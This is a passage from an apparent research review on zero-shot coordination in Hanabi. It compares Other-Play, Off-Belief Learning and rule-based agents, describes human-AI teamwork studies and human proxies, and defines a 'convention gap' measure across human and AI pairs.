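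Different ACHA agents could learn conflicting conventions. One used colour hints to indicate that its partner's fourth card was probably safe to discard, while another used the choice of colour to indicate which card to play. If the first agent hints "red" to the second, the second plays a card that the first may have wanted it to discard. Three such errors end the game with a score of zero. When Bard and colleagues paired ACHA with SmartBot, a rule-based agent, SmartBot crashed because ACHA made moves that SmartBot's rules treated as impossible.

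The Rainbow agents differed from one another much less. Separate runs produced nearly the same strategy, in which a rank hint usually meant that the newest card was playable. They would therefore have scored well in cross-play with one another, but those scores would have been weak evidence of how they play with anyone else.

### Training for an unfamiliar partner

Hu and colleagues designed Other-Play in 2020 to prevent codes that depend on arbitrary names. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of strategies with the highest average score *J*. Other-Play looks for the pair that scores best when a random relabelling of the game separates the two players:

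$$\text{Other-Play score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} J\big(A,\, r_k(B)\big)$$

Here *A* and *B* are the two players' strategies, and *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the *N* relabellings that leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi these are the ways of swapping the colours, and *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) counts 5! = 120 of them. In training, each player sees the cards with its own random shuffle of the colours, so one player's "blue" may be the other's "red".

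*Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes a typical self-play trick, hinting "blue" to make a partner play the leftmost card. A full code of this kind would assign one colour to each of the partner's five cards, and in self-play it would work every time. Under Other-Play a colour keeps its name only one time in five, so the partner would usually play the wrong card, and training would move away from the code. A rule such as "when a colour hint marks one card, play it" survives because it treats all colours alike.

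Hu and colleagues prove that if designers can agree on a training method but not on labels, none of them can do better by abandoning Other-Play while the others use it. But Other-Play still allows conventions that don't depend on colour, such as hinting a 3 to mean "discard your oldest card".

Other-Play also needs a list of the game's symmetries. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note that these are computationally hard to find in general. They instead train a series of agents, each of which learns to play with the one before it. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) keeps the idea of Other-Play but learns a broader set of transformations, including some that go beyond relabelling.

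In Off-Belief Learning, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced in 2021 along with the cat-and-dog game, a first-level agent interprets every earlier move as if the player had picked it at random. It still plans on the assumption that both players will play sensibly from now on. A player hinting at random would have no reason for choosing "red", so the agent takes the hint to mean only what it literally says. No private code can develop, and separate training runs arrive at much the same strategy. In the cat-and-dog game, such an agent gives up points to remove the barrier.

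A second-level agent interprets earlier moves as those of a first-level agent, which chooses hints to help a partner that takes them literally. It can therefore infer that a hinted card probably matters now, much as the pragmatic listener who hears "blue" favours the blue square. Researchers can repeat this step to create further levels. The resulting conventions come from the literal content of hints rather than from an accident of training.

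*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collects published two-player scores that show how much an agent's score depends on its partner. SAD is a self-play agent from 2019, and one version of it was also trained to predict whether its own cards were playable.

| Agent | With a copy | With separately trained agents | With people |
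|---|---|---|---|
| ACHA | 22.7 | 1.0 | – |
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | – |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

In self-play, the four agents score within 1.4 points of one another. Card prediction raises SAD's cross-play score from 3 to 21, almost level with Other-Play, but SAD with card prediction averaged only 9.2 with people. Test conditions differ across the table. The scores with people come from a small 2020 trial in which each person played one game with each agent. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the trial used partial scoring, so strict scoring could only have made the drop larger.

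### Which agents people prefer

Because Other-Play is trained to play with strangers, Siu and colleagues expected people to score higher with it than with SmartBot, and to like it better. In their 2021 experiment, 29 adults played three games with each agent, in varying order, without knowing which was which. After every game they rated their own play, the agent's play and the teamwork, and at the end they compared the two agents directly.

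The scores did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.71), though a test with so few people could have missed a moderate difference. But participants clearly favoured SmartBot on nearly every question, including trust and how well they understood the agent. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reports that they found the learning agent unpredictable and unreliable, and felt negatively about it even when the team scored well.

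Two agents are too few to show what people were reacting to. In a larger experiment, reported in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) asked which measurements of an agent, taken without people, would predict how people rate it. They had a large set of Hanabi agents play with one another, then chose eight for games with people: Other-Play; three levels of Off-Belief Learning; Any-Play, which trains with deliberately varied partners; SmartBot; a weaker rule-based agent called HolmesBot; and an agent that moved at random.

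Each of the 241 participants played four games with one agent and four with another, and the first game with each was for practice. The instructions called the partners only the "first bot" and the "second bot", so people knew they were playing with AI but could not bring opinions about a particular method to the game. Pay rose with the average score. Siu and colleagues added up six answers about teamwork, trust and understanding to get a teamwork rating of up to about 35 points.

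The Off-Belief agents received some of the highest ratings, above the rule-based agents, so people do not simply dislike agents that learn. The random agent came last. Other-Play and Any-Play rated poorly, although they had done best with AI partners built by other methods:

| Agent | With a copy | With other runs of the same method | With agents built by other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief, level 1 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 12.5 |
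| Off-Belief, level 2 | 23.4 | 23.3 | 14.8 |
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 13.5 |
| Other-Play | 23.9 | 23.0 | 16.4 |
| Any-Play | 23.1 | 22.0 | 16.1 |
| SmartBot | 23.3 | – | 10.4 |

People also scored fewer points with Other-Play and Any-Play than with the Off-Belief agents, so the order of these methods in the last column is wrong for points as well as for ratings. One likely reason is that the pool of AI partners included several versions of SAD, on which the Other-Play agent was built. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that a different pool could have given a different result.

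SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings in 2025. Siu and colleagues describe this as broadly in line with their earlier study, but it is hard to reconcile with the clear preference for SmartBot in 2021. The study designs may partly explain the difference, since every participant in 2021 compared the two agents side by side, while most participants in 2025 met only one or neither of them.

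The correlations between each measurement and the teamwork rating, leaving out the random agent, were modest:

| Measurement | Correlation with the teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| How closely each move depends on the partner's last move (best in the middle of the range) | 0.33 |
| Variety of actions | 0.30 |
| Score with other runs of the same method | 0.23 |
| Score in the games with people | 0.20 |
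| Score with a copy | 0.17 |
| Score with agents built by other methods | 0.05 (not significant) |
| How often the agent discards a card that it knows is playable | −0.20 |

Siu and colleagues emphasise that people's scores with an agent predicted their ratings of it less well than several measurements taken without people. Although 241 people took part, each AI-only measurement has one value per agent, so the correlations compare only seven agents. The score with other runs of the same method is available for only five of them, three of which are Off-Belief agents. Anything that sets the Off-Belief agents apart will therefore seem to predict good ratings, whether or not people care about it.

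The evidence about obvious blunders is better, because it does not depend on these averages. The game screen let people mark their partner's last move as questionable. In 43% of the agent's plays that they marked, the agent had enough information to tell that the card was unplayable. In 13% of the discards they marked, it had enough information to tell that the card was playable. Both kinds of move are rare in games between AI agents, so people apparently notice them and hold them against the agent. Siu and colleagues also estimate that discarding known playable cards one percentage point more often lowers the rating by nine points. But apart from the random agent, no agent did this in more than about 0.5% of its moves, so the estimate extrapolates beyond the data.

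Neither study included a human partner for comparison, but *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* did. In its Hanabi experiment, 94 students played two games with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent called Piers, and a Rainbow agent that had learned the game by playing with Piers. They rated how cooperative each partner had seemed on a scale from 1 to 6. People averaged 4.1, Piers 3.7 and Rainbow 2.4. Ratings of Piers and people did not differ significantly on a second scale, which measured the feeling of being a team.

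The purpose was to check that the questionnaires could distinguish good partners from bad ones, and the Rainbow agent was a predictably bad one. Agents that train with a single partner usually play poorly with others, so its 2.4 does not represent learning agents in general. The small gap between Piers and people may also reflect what participants knew when they gave their ratings. They learned whether a partner was human after the games but before filling in the questionnaire, so this could have affected their ratings but not their play. Students rated their own contribution at 4.5 to 4.7 with every partner, so they seem to have blamed their partners for bad games.

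### Human experts and AI agents behind random usernames

For their 2022 paper, Hu and colleagues wanted to know whether an AI agent could be a better partner for a stranger than a skilled person is. They started with about 240,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena and trained a behaviour clone on them. The clone averaged 19.7 points in self-play and was a poor model of strong players, who plan ahead. Hu and colleagues therefore combined it with search, in which a program plays out the likely results of each move. They weighted each move *a* by

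$$P(a) \propto \pi_{\text{clone}}(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where π_clone(*a*) is the probability that the clone makes the move, *Q*(*a*) is the score the search expects from it, and λ controls how closely the program sticks to human habits. Suppose that the clone would discard 60% of the time and give a certain hint 30% of the time, and that the hint is worth one extra point. With λ = 1, the hint's relative weight is 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82, which beats the discard's 0.60. With λ = 10, it is only 0.33, and the program discards as most people would. Using values from 1 to 10, Hu and colleagues produced models of players with different levels of skill.

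They then trained an agent to play well with all these models and penalized it for moves that people would be unlikely to make. During real games, the agent also ran a search to avoid disastrous errors. For comparison, they trained a simpler agent with only the plain clone as its partner, much as Carroll and colleagues had done in Overcooked.

The 56 testers came from board-game forums, social media and chat groups. Each played one game with each of the two agents and one with a human expert who had over 500 hours of experience. Everyone, including the agents, had a random username, and the site had no chat. The agents paused before moving, and paused longer when their choice was less certain, so that their speed would not reveal they were AI.

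| Testers | With a human expert | With the simpler agent | With the human-regularised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

Two of the testers were complete newcomers. Averaged over all testers, both agents scored higher as partners than the human experts, but each average has a standard error of 1.3 to 1.5 points, so a lead of two or three points is uncertain. Experts did best with other experts, who tend to know the same few sets of conventions, while beginners and intermediate players did better with the agents. Based on these averages, the human partners would have ranked first if two-thirds of the testers had been experts.

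Hu and colleagues suggest that the agents suited the weaker players because the agents had learned from games on BoardGameArena, which experts tend to avoid and where scores averaged 15.9 points. If so, the agents did better because they had learned from players like the testers. Someone who has practiced for 500 hours among experts expects inferences that a beginner doesn't make.

In a second experiment, experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents, and knew which agent they had each time. They averaged 22.2 points with the human-regularised agent and 21.2 with the simpler one, and achieved a perfect score in 32% and 23% of games respectively. Neither difference was significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.097 and 0.058). These experts scored about three points more with the human-regularised agent, and four more with the simpler one, than the expert testers in the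 first experiment. They may have scored higher because they had repeated games in which to learn each agent's habits, because they knew their partner was an AI, or because they earned 60 cents a point.

### A standard human proxy

An experiment like this is expensive. Each tester received a gift card worth $40 or $80, and the experts earned money even while they waited for a match. This produced 56 games per type of partner. No other laboratory can repeat the experiment with the same people. Dizdarević and colleagues designed the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge to replace the people with proxies that anyone can use.

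The clones were trained on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. In self-play, they lost all their lives in 11% to 18% of two-player games and in at least 66% of three-player games. Further training in self-play cut these rates to under half a percent. The final proxies average between 20.9 and 23.0 points in self-play, depending on the number of players.

Dizdarević and colleagues checked in several ways that the proxies still played like people. The two-player proxies predict 63% of human moves in games outside their training data, slightly fewer than the clones do. The proxies have about as much information about the cards they play as people do, and they give hints about as often. This is good evidence that the proxies resemble the players in the recordings, but it comes from games among people or among programs, so it does not show how those people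 would react to an unfamiliar AI partner.

To enter the challenge, a research team registers its experiment in advance and receives a key for a single run of 1,000 games. The proxies stay on the organisers' server, so nobody can train an agent on them directly. For training, the organisers released 3,079 human games, 1,858 for two players and 1,221 for three. They kept the number low to encourage methods that need little human data. In an optional second part, agents predict human moves.

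The baseline results for two players, under strict scoring, were:

| Agent | Human games in training | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief, level 4 | None | 21.0 | 22 |
| Trained with a clone | Released games | 19.4 | 20 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.0 | 16 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.9 | 19 |
| Clone improved by self-play | Released games | 12.8 | 15 |
| Self-play | None | 10.2 | 14 |
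| Clone | Released games | 2.1 | 0 |
| Trained with a clone (for reference) | Full dataset | 22.6 | 23 |

The Off-Belief agent beat every agent that used the released games. The agent that trained with a clone of the full dataset did better still, so human data helps when there is enough of it. Other-Play usually coordinated well but failed completely in a large share of games, which is why its median was 19 but its mean was 13.9. Dizdarević and colleagues had no three-player version of the Off-Belief agent, and no other agent trained for Hanabi averaged more than 14.0 in three-player games without the full dataset. They also tested a language model, DeepSeek-R1, in 100 games.

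Testing with a proxy can measure an agent's average score much more precisely. The human-regularised agent's average over 56 testers had a standard error of 1.3 points. If scores varied as much with a proxy, 1,000 games would reduce the standard error to 0.3 points.

The precision applies only to the proxies, and an agent can score very differently with a different proxy. Hu and colleagues report that earlier methods without human data, including Off-Belief Learning, scored around 16 points with a clone similar to theirs. The Off-Belief agent scored 21 with the hanab.live proxies, probably in part because these proxies are stronger players and seldom lose all their lives. The communities differ too. The released games from hanab.live average about 23 points and none scored below 13, while the unfiltered games from BoardGameArena averaged 15.9. An agent could therefore do well in the challenge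 and still confuse the kind of beginner who took part in the 2022 experiment.

The proxies also don't learn from one game to the next. They can respond to surprising moves within a game, because their choices depend on everything that has happened in it, but they carry nothing over to later games. In the 2021 experiment, by contrast, scores rose significantly between the first and second sets of games, most likely because the human participants were learning. An agent with odd but consistent habits could therefore score much better with a person over an evening of play without improving at all with a proxy.

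People can also lose trust in a partner and begin to put in less effort or play differently. Siu and colleagues point out that agents trained on human games probably miss this. In recordings of games between people, partners rarely behave as strangely as some AI agents do. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate test of their proxies is to have people play with them and compare the experience and scores with those from games between people.

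## The convention gap in Hanabi: what hints convey and how points are counted

A Hanabi score depends on how well players interpret hints, but also on how they discard, how many risks they take and the order of the deck. Fukushima and colleagues looked for a measure tied more closely to hints. They compare how often the cards people play fail with how often those cards would fail if hints conveyed only their literal content.

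### Predicting failures from literal content

For every card played, Fukushima and colleagues calculate a literal failure probability. This is the chance that the card does not fit on its pile, given the hints its holder has received and the cards its holder can see. Like a literal listener, the calculation takes no account of why the partner chose a hint. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the share of plays that actually failed:

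$$\text{convention gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{p}_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

*N* is the number of plays, *p̂ᵢ* is the literal failure probability of play *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if that play failed and 0 if it succeeded. If we expect 30% of plays to fail based on the literal content of the hints and only 5% do, the gap is 25 percentage points.

In the paper's worked example, hints have shown that a card is red or blue and that it is not a 1. The red pile has reached 1 and the blue pile 3, so the card is playable only if it is the red 2 or the blue 4. The player can see some of the other copies on the piles, among the discards or in the partner's hand:

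| Possible card | Copies in the deck | Copies in view | Copies left | Playable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

Eight copies remain and three of them are playable, so the literal failure probability is 5/8.

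The other cards in the player's hand can change this figure. If earlier hints had identified one of them as the last unseen red 2, this card could not be a red 2, and the probability would rise to 5/7. Fukushima and colleagues therefore count every possible hand that fits the hints, rather than treating each card separately.

### When the gap should be zero

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold:

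- The shuffle is fair, so every order of the deck is equally likely.
- The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through what those choices visibly reveal, such as which cards a hint points out.
- The player acts only on the record of the game, without outside information such as a chat message.

The second condition holds for a partner who hints at random. Suppose the partner picks one of the player's five cards at random and tosses a coin to decide whether to name its colour or rank. If the first and fourth cards are the only red ones, the chance of the hint "red" is 2/5 × 1/2, or 1/5. That chance is the same whether the red cards are 1s or 4s, so the player learns only which cards are red.

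The proof applies Bayes' rule to all the ways the deck could have been shuffled. A fair shuffle makes them equally likely at the start, and the record of the game then rules some out. Under the second and third conditions, each remaining shuffle was equally likely to lead to the moves the two players made, so the remaining shuffles are still equally likely. The literal failure probability is the share of these shuffles in which the card fails, so it is the card's true chance of failing. Over many games, the differences between predicted and actual failures average out.

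A sensible partner breaks the second condition. Suppose the partner in the worked example was three times as likely to give those hints if the card was playable. The three playable copies then count for nine and the five others for five, so the true chance of failure is 5/14, or 36%, rather than the literal 62.5%. A player who often plays cards like this one will have a gap of about 27 percentage points.

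So if the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a gap that persists over many games shows that the partner's choices depended on the hidden cards in some way not captured by the hints' literal content. Fukushima and colleagues also tested the calculation on simulated partners that hint blindly, and found a gap of −0.01 percentage points over 2.06 million plays.

### Results for the three kinds of pairs

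All the games had two players. The human-human games came from hanab.live, which also supplied the games for Dizdarević and colleagues' proxies. Fukushima and colleagues downloaded the 1,500 most recent standard games in February 2026. They kept finished games, removed those with known bots and excluded the plays of other accounts that looked automated, which left 425 games. The human-AI games came from a public collection of 2,040 games in which 228 people played with one of three AI agents. Fukushima and colleagues also ran 4,900 AI-AI games among seven agents that follow fixed rules.

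| Pairs | Plays | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-human | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| Human-AI, people's plays only | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| AI-AI | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The AI-AI result mostly reflects caution. In 81.7% of AI-AI plays, the hints and visible cards already proved that the card was playable. The predicted and actual failure rates for these proven cards are both zero, so playing them adds nothing to the gap, however much the partner's hints conveyed. Four of the seven agents played only proven cards. Such cards made up only 42% of plays in human-human pairs and 35% of people's plays with AI partners. When Fukushima and colleagues excluded plays of proven cards, the gaps were +45.2 for human-human pairs, +25.2 for people with AI partners and −3.5 for AI-AI pairs.

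Only three of the simulated agents took risks. Two, Piers and Van den Bergh, play a card if its chance of success is at least 60%, and their risky plays failed about as often as the literal content of the hints predicted. The negative figure comes from the third, Flawed, which plays a card with only a 25% chance of success. *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents* (2017), which introduced Flawed, describes it as playing badly unless its partner understands it and gives it the information it needs. Its partners here did not adapt to it, and 47% of its plays failed, compared with a predicted 42%. Without Flawed's own plays, the AI-AI gap is +0.06.

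Human-human pairs also chose better cards than a cautious literal player would have. For each turn when someone played a card, Fukushima and colleagues identified the card in that person's hand with the lowest literal failure probability. Those cards would have failed 15.6% of the time, three times as often as the cards people played. Always playing the card the partner had hinted most recently would have failed 26.7% of the time, so people were not simply following that rule. The timing of hints still helped predict which card they chose, even after the researchers adjusted for each card's literal risk.

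### Conventions and untouched cards

Players say that a hint "touches" the cards it points out. A published convention can turn a hint with little literal content into an instruction about one of these cards. The H-Group, a community of Hanabi players, publishes its conventions online, and its players agree on them before a game. According to the H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, a hint normally focuses on one card. If the hint touches the oldest card that no earlier hint has touched, that card is the focus. Otherwise the focus is the leftmost of the newly touched cards, and the hint normally means that the player should play it. Under the good-touch principle, the other touched cards should all be useful eventually.

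Suppose a partner who holds no red cards opens the game by hinting "red", touching two of the player's cards but not the oldest. Three of the ten red cards in the deck are 1s, so a player who takes the hint literally would give the left-hand card of the two a 30% chance of being playable. Under the H-Group's convention, the player can be fairly confident that it is a red 1. If it is, the play succeeds despite a predicted failure rate of 70%, which sharply raises the convention gap.

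Most of the human-human gap comes from cards like this, which a single hint has touched:

| Hints that touched the card | Pairs | Plays | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Human-human | 484 | 68.5% | 22.3% | +46.2 |
| None | Human-AI | 778 | 72.2% | 84.3% | −12.2 |
| None | AI-AI | 3,748 | 62.2% | 75.2% | −13.0 |
| One | Human-human | 5,884 | 41.1% | 5.5% | +35.6 |
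| One | Human-AI | 10,500 | 48.9% | 24.2% | +24.7 |
| One | AI-AI | 19,424 | 12.5% | 11.9% | +0.6 |
| Two or more | Human-human | 2,649 | 3.3% | 1.7% | +1.6 |
| Two or more | Human-AI | 4,194 | 8.3% | 7.4% | +0.9 |
| Two or more | AI-AI | 39,307 | 0.5% | 0.6% | −0.1 |

The gap can never exceed the predicted failure rate. That rate is low for cards that two or more hints have touched, because the player usually knows both their colour and rank, so the gap for those cards must be small. Cards touched once account for 23.2 of the gap's 26.2 percentage points in human-human pairs, and untouched cards for only 2.5, because people rarely play them.

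The gap for untouched cards changes sign when the partner is an AI agent. One likely reason is that if a partner hints playable cards first, a card it has had several chances to hint but hasn't is probably not playable. A literal listener ignores this, so a player who gambles on such a card will fail more often than the literal calculation predicts. Fukushima and colleagues consider this explanation consistent with their data but did not test it.

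People in human-human pairs evidently had ways of telling which untouched cards were safe. The finesse, in which Ben plays a card that nobody has hinted, shows how this can work, although that example needs a third player. The literal content of hints also helped, because a hint of "red" means the untouched cards are not red. Hints had ruled out at least one colour or rank for 78% of the untouched cards these pairs played. Those cards failed 15% of the time, compared with 49% for the rest. But the literal calculation already counts these exclusions, so they cannot explain the gap by themselves.

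### Full, Intentional and Outer

The three AI partners come from a 2017 experiment reported in *An Intentional AI for Hanabi*. Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba argue that people look for a purpose behind an agent's moves and can therefore misread a hint that only gives information. Suppose someone has four red cards, none playable. The hint "red" rules out many possibilities, which suits a program that waits to play until it is certain. A person is likely to conclude that one of the four must be playable and play one.

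Outer, the baseline, gives information that its partner lacks. Intentional first sets a goal for each of the person's cards: play it, discard it or keep it, with an option to discard cards that have a spare copy. It then predicts how the person would respond to every possible hint, assuming that people play a card the hint points to if it might be playable. It rejects any hint that could make the person play or discard the wrong card. It scores each remaining hint by adding 3 points for each correct play the hint should lead to, 2 for each discard of a useless card and 1 for each discard of a card with a spare copy, and gives the hint with the highest score.

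Suppose a person starts a game with a red 1, a red 4, a blue 3, a green 3 and a white 5. Only the red 1 is playable. Intentional hints "1", which touches only that card, rather than "red", which might lead the person to play the red 4. In the published code that Fukushima and colleagues examined, Outer also starts from a playable card but hints its colour or rank at random. Half the time it would hint "red" here, and the person would have to guess between two cards.

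Full chooses hints the way Intentional does, but it also treats the hints it receives as instructions. If a person's hint touches a card that could be playable, Full plays it, whereas Intentional and Outer wait until a card is certain to be playable.

The software picked one of the three agents at random for each game. People took similar literal risks with all of them but had very different results:

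| Partner | Predicted failures of people's plays | Actual failures | Gap | Share of predicted failures avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 | 63% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 | 54% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 | 15% |

Two people contributed 53% of all the human plays, so their habits could have distorted these averages. Without them, the gap was still 17.6 percentage points larger with Full than with Outer, and 14.9 points larger with Intentional than with Outer. Of the 69 people who played with both Full and Outer, 57 had a larger gap with Full, including all 22 who had played at least three games with each. The comparison between Intentional and Outer was just as one-sided. Whether the gap is larger with Full or Intentional depends on whether each play or each person counts equally, so the data do not show a clear order between the two.

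The hints themselves differed in a way that supports Eger and colleagues' argument:

| Partner | Cards touched per hint | Possibilities eliminated, whole hand | Possibilities eliminated, touched cards | Touched cards that were playable | Failures when the person played a card next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.52 | 36.5% | 74.1% | 57.4% | 7.6% |
| Intentional | 1.52 | 36.2% | 74.1% | 59.3% | 8.3% |
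| Outer | 1.78 | 39.0% | 68.4% | 43.5% | 30.8% |

Outer's hints gave the most literal information, eliminating the most possibilities over the whole hand, yet people failed about four times as often after them. Hints that touch more cards tend to eliminate more possibilities. In a hand of five unknown cards, each card could be any of 25 colour and rank combinations, which makes 125 possibilities. A hint that touches one card leaves 5 possibilities for that card and 20 for each of the others, so it eliminates 40 of the 125, or 32%. A hint that touches two cards eliminates 55, or 44%, but the player then has to work out which of the two to play.

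Outer may work better with partners that use the same reasoning. In the simulated games, a separate implementation of the same idea averaged 14.4 points with a copy of itself, while people averaged 2.9 points with the 2017 Outer under strict scoring. The comparison is only suggestive because the programs and test conditions differ.

### One game under two scoring rules

Suppose a pair has 14 points and one life left, and the last player to move is deciding whether to play a card that has a 60% chance of failing.

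| Final score | Strict scoring | Partial scoring |
|---|---|---|
| The card fits | 15 | 15 |
| The card fails | 0 | 14 |
| Average if the player plays it | 6.0 | 14.4 |
| The player gives a hint or discards instead | 14 | 14 |

Partial scoring rewards playing the card, and on the last turn it would do so however small the chance of success. Under strict scoring, the player should play the card only if that chance is above 14/15, or about 93%.

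Eger and colleagues used partial scoring to make their results comparable with earlier papers. According to Fukushima and colleagues, partial scoring is still common in studies with people, while strict scoring is standard in benchmarks for reinforcement learning agents.

They calculated the averages in both ways:

| Pairs | Games lost on the third mistake | Average score in the other games | Average cards on the piles in lost games | Strict average | Partial average |
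|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-human | 20.5% | 23.3 | 8.9 | 18.5 | 20.3 |
| Human-AI | 57.4% | 16.9 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 12.1 |
| AI-AI | 26.0% | 14.5 | 3.5 | 10.7 | 11.7 |

Human-AI pairs trail AI-AI pairs by 3.5 points under strict scoring but are ahead by 0.4 points under partial scoring, a lead small enough to be chance. Human-AI pairs lost more than half their games, and those games ended with an average of 8.4 cards on the piles. Partial scoring counts these cards, which adds almost 5 points to the human-AI average but only 1 to the AI-AI average.

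The near-tie also depends on which agents were in the simulation. Every AI-AI game lost on a third mistake involved Flawed, and 98% of the games with Flawed ended that way. Without those games, the AI-AI average would be about 14.5 under either rule, and human-AI pairs would trail by about 2 points with partial scoring and 7 with strict scoring. The human-AI average also combines results that vary by agent, with strict averages ranging from 2.9 for Outer to 12.1 for Intentional. Comparing human-AI and AI-AI scores in general therefore means little without a list of the agents.

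The convention gap is based on failed plays, not the final score, so recalculating the points afterwards does not change it. The scoring rule players think applies could still affect the gap, because it influences which risks they take.

### Large gaps without good play or understanding

A large gap can accompany poor results, as it did for Full. Literal content predicted that 32.3% of Full's own plays would fail, but only 15.4% did, a gap of +16.9 percentage points. Intentional's gap was zero because it almost never played an unproven card. However, a third mistake loses the game, and Full made 917 mistakes in 5,965 plays, while Intentional made 3 in 4,979. Pairs with Full lost 61% of their games this way, compared with 26% for pairs with Intentional. Under strict scoring, pairs with Full averaged 7.2 points and pairs with Intentional averaged 12.1.

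NC State, where Eger and colleagues worked, nevertheless reports that participants in the 2017 experiment found Full, the version with full intentions, more fun to play with and more intentional than the other programs. If so, the convention gap and people's enjoyment are both consistent with Full's tendency to act on hints, which strict scoring penalises heavily.

A receiver can also produce a positive gap without understanding anything. Fukushima and colleagues paired IGGI, an agent that hints playable cards, with a simulated receiver that always plays the newest card touched by the hint it has just received. The receiver made no inference about its partner, yet its gap was +15.5, close to the +16.4 for people with AI partners. 31% of its plays failed. The name "convention gap" can therefore mislead, because a partner who prefers to hint useful cards will produce a gap without any shared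 convention.

Nor is a large gap peculiar to people. Fukushima and colleagues ran 1,000 self-play games at each level of Off-Belief Learning, in which the first level takes earlier moves literally and higher levels infer more from them. They included a fifth level that Hu and colleagues had released without reporting on it in their 2021 paper:

| Level | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap | Average score |
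|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 | 21.1 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 | 23.5 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 | 24.0 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 | 24.1 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 | 24.2 |

The higher-level agents played cards that looked riskier to a literal listener, yet they failed less often than the first-level agent. The gap's steady rise is good evidence that it responds to the kind of inference it is supposed to detect, although Fukushima and colleagues tested only one trained agent per level. The rise also shows that the −0.6 for AI-AI pairs applies to one group of cautious, rule-based programs, not to AI agents in general. Scores hardly changed after the second level while the gap grew by another 9 percentage points, so the gap seems to be a better measure of how much a pair relies on inference than of how many points the inference earns.

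A gap near zero can also hide large errors in opposite directions. When a level-1 agent moved first and played with a level-5 partner, its overall gap was only +0.1. Its gap was −19.5 for untouched cards, but small positive gaps on its far more numerous other plays offset this. The level-1 agent was apparently missing what its partner conveyed by leaving a card out of a hint.

### Experienced pairs and old partners

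The difference between +26.2 for human-human pairs and +16.4 for people with AI partners does not measure how much worse AI agents are as partners, because the two sets of games come from different websites and different groups of people. Fukushima and colleagues expect players on hanab.live to rely on conventions more than casual players do. The AI partners were rule-based programs from 2017, much older than the agents that Siu and colleagues tested with people. The website's records also cannot rule out chat or revealing pauses, either of which would break the third condition of the proof.

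In the human-human games, pairs of experts had a gap of +29.1 and pairs of beginners +21.1. Beginners avoided 64% of the failures predicted from literal content, close to the 63% for people playing with Full. Fukushima and colleagues sorted players by their scores in these same games, so the categories partly reflect the results they are supposed to explain. Still, at least some of the apparent advantage of human partners probably comes from experience.

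Programs can also match the human-human figure when they follow similar conventions. Fukushima and colleagues excluded the plays of 29 accounts that showed signs of automation, such as two accounts with identical timing. Those plays had a gap of +29.8, slightly above the human-human figure. Some of the accounts may belong to people, but bots on the site are known to use H-Group-style conventions.

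### Language models that played almost only certain cards

In an appendix, Fukushima and colleagues paired a new version of Full with three language models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.6-A3B. They ran the last two with and without written step-by-step reasoning, which made five configurations, and each played 50 games. The prompt contained the rules, the state of the game, an analysis of what each card could be, and a list of conventions that carried over from one game to the next. The list began with advice to assume that the partner is rational and cooperative.

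| Model | Plays by the model | Share that were certain to succeed | Model's gap | Full's gap with this partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 158 | 96% | +1.3 | +24.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 190 | 71% | −1.4 | +29.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning | 171 | 97% | −0.2 | +37.8 |
| Qwen3.6-A3B | 95 | 82% | +5.8 | +11.8 |
| Qwen3.6-A3B with reasoning | 112 | 86% | +1.9 | +13.0 |

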